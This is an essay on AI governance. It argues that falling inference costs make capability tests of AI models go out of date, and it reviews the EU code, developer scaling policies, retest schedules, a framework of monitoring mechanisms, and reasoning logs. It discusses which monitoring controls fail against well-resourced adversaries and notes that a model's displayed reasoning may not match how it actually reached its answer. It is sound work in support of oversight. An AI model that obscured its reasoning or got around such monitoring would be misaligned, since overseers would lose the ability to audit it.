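Every test of a model's dangerous abilities has an inference budget, whether or not the tester states one. Suppose a developer tests a new model on hacking tasks and allows $100 of inference per task, because it thinks a small criminal group would spend no more. If the model then becomes three times cheaper to run each year, the same $100 buys nine times as much inference after two years. To cover two years of use, the developer would have had to allow $900 per task at release. In general,

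test budget = user's budget × (yearly fall in cost)^(years covered)

The table follows the example for a model that costs $1 per million tokens at release.

| Tokens per task | Cost at release | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | $100 | $33 | $11 |
| 300 million | $300 | $100 | $33 |
| 900 million | $900 | $300 | $100 |

A threefold yearly fall in running costs is high for a single model, because much of the fall in AI prices comes from new models. Better serving software and cheaper chips might together cut the cost of running an existing model by a factor of 1.7 to 2.9 a year, which would put the two-year budget at roughly $290 to $820.

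In AISI's cybersecurity tests, models with a twentyfold larger budget completed tasks about seven times as long. At the same rate, a ninefold larger budget would let them complete tasks about four times as long. A model that could do a two-hour hacking job for $100 at release could then do an eight-hour job for $100 two years later, without any change to its weights.

Repeated attempts have a similar effect. A model with a 2 per cent chance of breaking into a system on each try has a 22 per cent chance of succeeding within 12 tries and an 89 per cent chance within 108 tries, nine times as many.

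Caparelli Piochi calls this problem "evaluation staleness": a test at one inference budget doesn't describe what the model can do at a larger one.

### What the European code asks for

Independent experts drafted the EU's Code of Practice for the European Commission as a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces the part on systemic risk. Companies can comply with the Act in other ways, but the Commission's power to enforce the underlying rules was due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

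The code mentions inference several times but never sets a budget for tests:

| Part of the code | What the developer must do | Does a fall in running cost count? |
|---|---|---|
| Test methods | Match the means of likely attackers, for example by adapting the compute used in tests | Only if the developer considers future prices |
| Safety margin | Allow for changes after the assessment, such as improved capabilities | Arguably, but the code gives no size for the margin |
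| Lighter tests | Repeat them at trigger points, which may include inference compute | Only if the developer chooses such a trigger |
| Report updates | Revise the risk report if capabilities change materially, for example through an "increase in inference compute" | Arguably |
| Six-monthly reports | Send an updated report on its most capable models, with some exceptions | Only while the model is among them |

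The rule on report updates comes closest to covering cheaper inference. It clearly applies when a developer raises the maximum amount of reasoning that customers can buy. It's less clear whether it applies when the maximum stays the same and customers buy more because the price has fallen. By its own terms, the code should be interpreted in light of its purpose, which favours applying the rule in this case too, but a developer could reasonably disagree.

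The six-monthly reports won't reliably fill this gap, because the model will probably no longer be among its developer's most capable after two years, when the budget in the example is out of date by a factor of nine.

Developers could close the gap without any change to the code. Each must already state the foreseeable conditions under which its case for releasing a model would stop holding, and must update its report if one of them comes about. Running cost could be one of those conditions:

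retest when the price per token falls below the attacker's budget ÷ the tokens used in the test

If the developer tested with 300 million tokens per task and expects attackers to spend $100, it would have to test again once the price fell below $0.33 per million tokens.

The code specifies the resources of one kind of attacker, but only for the separate task of protecting a model's weights from theft. This attacker is a group of about ten professionals with several months and up to €1 million. Testers could use the same group to work out a realistic inference budget.

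### What developers promise and report

The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is Anthropic's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. In the July version, the company promises a risk report every three to six months, covering all the models it offers to the public. This is better than the code in one respect, because an older model stays in the reports for as long as customers can use it. But the main text sets no inference budget for tests. The policy requires an extra analysis between reports only when Anthropic releases a riskier or more capable model or uses one internally.

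Neither the European code nor the main text of Anthropic's policy names a fall in running cost as a reason to test again.

One of Anthropic's danger thresholds includes cost. A model would cross that threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers "at competitive costs", which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. Suppose a model could do their work at 12 times the cost of employing them. If its running cost fell to a third, it would cost four times as much as the staff and would cross the threshold without further training. The change should appear in the next regular risk report, but that report could be six months away.

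Developers do sometimes use large budgets in practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight companies reported about their tests:

- OpenAI gave GPT-5 12 attempts at each hacking challenge.
- Anthropic reported five attempts in a virology test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and flexible token limits in hacking tests.
- Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 10 to 50 attempts in its hacking tests. In tests of AI research it reported both 43 runs of 45 minutes and 16 runs of two hours, which come to about 32 hours each.
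- For Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, the comparison found no mention of any such methods.

These figures make it hard to tell when a test has gone out of date. Twelve attempts might cost $5 or $5,000, depending on how long each runs, so an outsider can't work out who could afford them now or a year later.

### Publishing a curve instead of a score

Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers test dangerous capabilities at the largest inference budget they will offer, using benchmarks that cover several budgets. No single answer can then exceed the tested budget, even if prices fall.

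Agents can get around a limit on each call, but a curve of scores against tokens would still cover them if it counted every token they used on a task. Anyone could then convert the tokens into money at the current price. In the example, a reader two years after release would look up the score at 900 million tokens, the amount $100 would buy by then.

The developer may not need a separate test for every token budget. If it runs each task with up to 900 million tokens and records how many the model had used when it succeeded, it can calculate the success rate at any smaller budget. It would still need to test repeated attempts separately, because ten short runs can give quite different results from one long run.

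*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, suggests a similar change in what tests try to measure. Developers can't realistically find the most a model could ever do, so they increasingly ask what an attacker with given resources could get from it over a given period. If that period includes the next two years, they also have to forecast running costs.

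The paper describes forecasting as especially promising for inference, because researchers are finding regular relationships between inference compute and performance. A developer might therefore test up to 300 million tokens and extrapolate the results to 900 million. This would be cheaper than testing all the way to 900 million, but riskier. In one of AISI's simulated attacks, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a curve that stopped at 10 million would have been flat at zero, with no sign of the later successes.

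Developers can test the effect of a larger inference budget directly. To find out what a ninefold fall in running cost would do, a developer can give its current model nine times as many tokens. It can't run the same kind of test on a larger model that doesn't exist yet. An early version of Anthropic's policy called for a sixfold "scaling buffer", a safety margin for further growth in its models. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that its tests in one area weren't designed to establish that margin, and that its methods couldn't predict it with confidence.

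### When to test again

A developer can also test more than once. With 500 tasks, a single test at $900 per task would cost up to $450,000. The developer could instead test at release and again a year later, each time using enough inference to cover the following 12 months. Each test would cost up to $300 per task at the prices of the day, or up to $300,000 for both. Testing every six months would cost more, about $346,000, because the developer would repeat more of the work. These figures leave out staff time, which favours fewer tests.

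A fixed testing schedule is easy to check but can miss sudden changes. Goemans and colleagues recommend that developers also watch benchmark rankings, research papers and online forums, and retest released models when someone finds a better way to use them. For example, they cite a new method of using extra inference that brought Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, level with OpenAI's larger o3-mini at its high setting.

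Frequent testing can lower the quality of each test. Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months. The company finished one round three days late because its staff wanted more time to draw out the model's abilities. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. It also found that some earlier tests had left out basic methods, such as making several attempts and keeping the best. A careful test every six months is probably more useful than a poor one every three, as long as the test budget allows for prices to fall between tests.

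### Reporting how many copies a developer can run

Testing a model doesn't show how many copies of it could work at once, which matters for risks such as automated hacking. For each model, a developer could also report its number of chips, how many tokens per second each chip produces at a given speed per user, and how many copies that allows.

For the 1,000-chip cluster described earlier, the report would have shown 88,000 copies before a threefold improvement in serving software and 264,000 after it. A regulator who received only the number of chips would have seen no change. The European code lists "rapid inference" and the ability to run in parallel among the sources of systemic risk, but it doesn't require developers to report a figure like this.

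Much of the raw data already exists because AI companies count the tokens in every request for billing, and many list reasoning and cached tokens separately. These records measure customer use, but a company with idle chips could run far more copies of a model than its customers are using. To estimate capacity, it would have to measure its servers' output under full load.

### Ansari's twenty mechanisms

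In April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) noted that nobody had yet produced a comprehensive framework for governing inference. In September, Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, set out twenty mechanisms that could form part of one. Six monitor what a model is doing, seven verify that the monitoring is accurate, and seven restrict what the model or its users can do. Ansari rated how ready each one is, using documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon:

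| Rating | Meaning | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A major provider already uses the underlying technology | 15 | Token counts, limits on use, output filters |
| Near-term | The technology exists but needs two to three years of work | 2 | Proof that a model ran in a secure part of a chip |
| Requires research | Key parts are missing, and may take five to ten years | 2 | Mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer |
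| Speculative | Nobody uses it in practice | 1 | Measuring the energy used by each request |

A second person rated seven of the mechanisms independently and agreed with Ansari on five. The other two ratings differed by one step.

A mechanism counts as "currently deployable" if a company could switch it on, even if someone could get around it. Ansari therefore also rated each mechanism against 12 kinds of adversary, combining three levels of resources with four roles: the model's developer, the organisation running it, a user, and someone who retrains it.

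Thirteen of the 20 mechanisms are adequate against users with few resources, but only three are adequate against users with the resources of a state. If a state runs the model itself, 17 are inadequate and three give only partial protection. Most of the mechanisms depend on the cooperation of the company running the model, but a state can run it in its own data centres with the filters and records switched off.

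Two of the three partial protections rely on cryptography, which a state could defeat only by compromising the keys or the systems that check them. The third limits how much each customer can use. Ansari reasons that even a state would have to go through a commercial platform to reach commercial scale. This seems to overstate the protection, since a state with enough chips and a downloaded model wouldn't need a platform.

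The ratings are one researcher's judgements, but the main result doesn't depend on their details. A regulator can use reporting rules to learn about companies that cooperate, but the rules can't do much about an uncooperative government.

Ansari also considered a mechanism for counting the work of the draft models used in speculative decoding. It didn't make the list because it had at most one academic source and none of the four companies offered it. Developers would need it only if they reported in FLOP.

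### Logging the model's reasoning

The remaining gap Caparelli Piochi identifies is "reasoning opacity". Some companies hide a model's reasoning from outsiders, and the reasoning they show may not reflect how the model reached its answer. According to Ansari, Anthropic can show customers the full reasoning or a summary, while OpenAI shows only summaries. Google shows the full reasoning in its own console but not to programs that use the model.

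The poster proposes that companies log a model's full reasoning in high-risk uses and let auditors see it on request. Companies would also have to disclose training methods that make the reasoning less reliable as evidence.

Cheaper inference makes these logs much longer. Ten million tokens of reasoning is about 7.5 million words, which would take a person 500 hours to read at 250 words per minute. Auditors would have to use AI models to read most of it, which would also get cheaper. Caparelli Piochi says in the poster that none of the proposed reforms needs a research breakthrough. Keeping the logs doesn't need one, but Caparelli Piochi also accepts that they're useful only if they reflect the model's actual reasoning, and researchers don't yet know how to guarantee this.

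### Secrecy, expense and open models

Companies have good commercial reasons to keep their running costs secret, because anyone who knows the cost and the price can work out the profit. Anthropic lets outside reviewers criticise its risk reports in public but forbids them to disclose a model's architecture, cost or size. Publishing a curve of scores against tokens avoids most of this problem, since it doesn't reveal cost. A report on capacity reveals more, so a developer might give it only to the regulator.

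The curve has a different drawback, since it would show attackers how much they need to spend. The European code allows for this by letting developers remove sensitive details from the public summary while giving the Commission's AI Office the full report.

Outsiders usually don't need to know what a closed model costs to run, because customers pay the list price. Zhu found that the price of a given model falls by only about 10 per cent a year. At that rate, $100 buys after two years what $123 bought at release, so a test at $100 per task would be only slightly out of date for ordinary customers. It would be more out of date for the developer's own staff and agents, who use the model at cost, and for anyone who steals the weights.

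Monitoring individual requests would also affect users' privacy. Ansari compares it to surveillance of communications and says the law on it is underdeveloped. Goemans and colleagues add that misuse may need too little inference to stand out from ordinary heavy use. More efficient serving software makes misuse harder to spot, because the same attack takes fewer chip-hours.

The cost of testing a model depends partly on how long it stays worth testing. An attacker with $100 two years from now probably won't choose today's model, since newer ones will do the same work for less. Retests are therefore most useful in the first year or so, while the model is still among the best available for the money. A threefold margin at release would cover a year even at the high rate in the example.

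Open models need the largest margin at release. If a later test shows that a closed model has become dangerous at current prices, its developer can restrict access, add safeguards or withdraw it. The developer of an open model can't do any of this for copies that people have already downloaded. A test at $900 per task could be a burden for a small company. The test would cost $450,000 in total, about 8 per cent of the cost of the $5.6 million training run in the earlier example.

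A public body such as AISI could pay for later tests of open models, since the tests require only the published weights. Although it couldn't undo a model's release, it could use the results to warn the companies and governments most at risk to strengthen their defences before attacks became cheap.
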